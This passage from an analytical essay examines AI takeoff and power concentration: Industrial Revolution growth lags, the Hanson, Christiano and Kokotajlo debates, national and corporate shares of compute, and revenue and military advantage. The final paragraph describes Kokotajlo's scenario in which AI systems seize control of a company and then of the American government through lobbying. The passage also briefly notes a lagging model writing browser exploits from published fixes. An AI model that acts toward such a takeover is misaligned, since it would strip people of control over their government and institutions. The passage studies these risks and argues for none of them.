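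The lag formula shows how a slow transition could have such unequal results. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years. The first country to start growing is then 1.8 times as rich per person as one that starts 30 years later, and seven times as rich as one that starts a century later. In an economy that doubles every month, a lag of less than three months would produce the same sevenfold gap.

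The Industrial Revolution is therefore good evidence for Hanson's claim that one inventor is unlikely to take over the world, but it does little to show that gains spread evenly. Its implications for AI depend on whether AI companies turn out to be more like factories or countries. They resemble factories as long as they hire from one another, buy the same chips and sell to the same customers. A company that relied mostly on its own AI researchers, chips and secrets would be more like a country.

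Christiano rejected Kokotajlo's conclusion for companies but accepted something close to it for countries. In a reply quoted in Kokotajlo's review, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. Hanson's main argument against a local takeoff doesn't apply to a large country, because it doesn't need to outgrow the world from a tiny starting share.

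### Who has the computing power

The United States has a much larger share of AI computing power than any single company does. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. By another Epoch AI estimate, Google has about a quarter of the total, OpenAI and Meta 11% each, and Anthropic 6%.

The United States already has more than twice as much AI computing power as the rest of the world combined, measured by where the chips are located, but foreign customers can rent those chips. The chips also belong to competing companies, so the government would have to take control of the chips or make the companies cooperate before the country could act as a single project.

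Many of the developers trying to catch up have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that clever methods, copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold difference. Rich labs can also copy what poorer ones publish, and some improvements help most in the largest training runs. Followers spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy finished training methods.

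Even so, Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI suspects this is because the gap in computing power has not changed much. Export controls and the American construction boom could widen that gap over the next two or three years. Automated research could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

Among the leading American companies, the ranking is less stable. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year. If these rates continued, Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's would double in about two and a half years. Both companies are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic spends close to \$40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, about one part in 2,500 of a \$100 trillion world economy. That spending would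 have to double more than eleven times to match the rest of the economy.

### Revenue and military strength

A small lead in ability can produce a much larger lead in revenue. If one AI lawyer wins slightly more cases than another at the same price, most clients may hire the better one. But the revenue can disappear just as quickly when a rival releases something better or cheaper. Losing revenue matters more when growth is fast, because the company can't buy the chips it would have bought with that income.

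Computing power would matter more for a country's total output than a small difference between models. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on AI competition between states, argues that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of economic power, much as its workforce is today. If two countries use equally good models but one has seven times as many chips, that country can run seven times as many AI workers, an advantage that tests of the models would not reveal.

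Military strength depends on still other advantages. When a commenter objected that AI projects were tiny compared with the world, Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later. Income was a poor guide to who would win, but technology was only part of Cortés's advantage. He also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

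A large technological lead can also fail to bring control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its opponents' heavy weapons came mostly from a war that had ended in 1989, but the United States still lost politically. Another commenter argued that the German army of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industries that supplied it did not yet exist. A nuclear-armed country with a tenth of its rival's output can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive one. An AI-based lead would be decisive against such a country only if it let the rival disable those missiles or stop them in flight.

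In cybersecurity, a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches every user, and an attacker can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. In offline tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about \$1,000 each. The model was more than half a year behind the best closed models in hacking, but it only had to work out the exploit before users received the fix.

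A company could also gain military power without fighting a state. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take control of the American government, possibly after its AI systems had taken control of the company. That would require a large lead in persuasion and political skill over other companies and the government's defenders. The company would not need to match the world's output first, because that government already controls an army and has authority over most of the world's AI chips.
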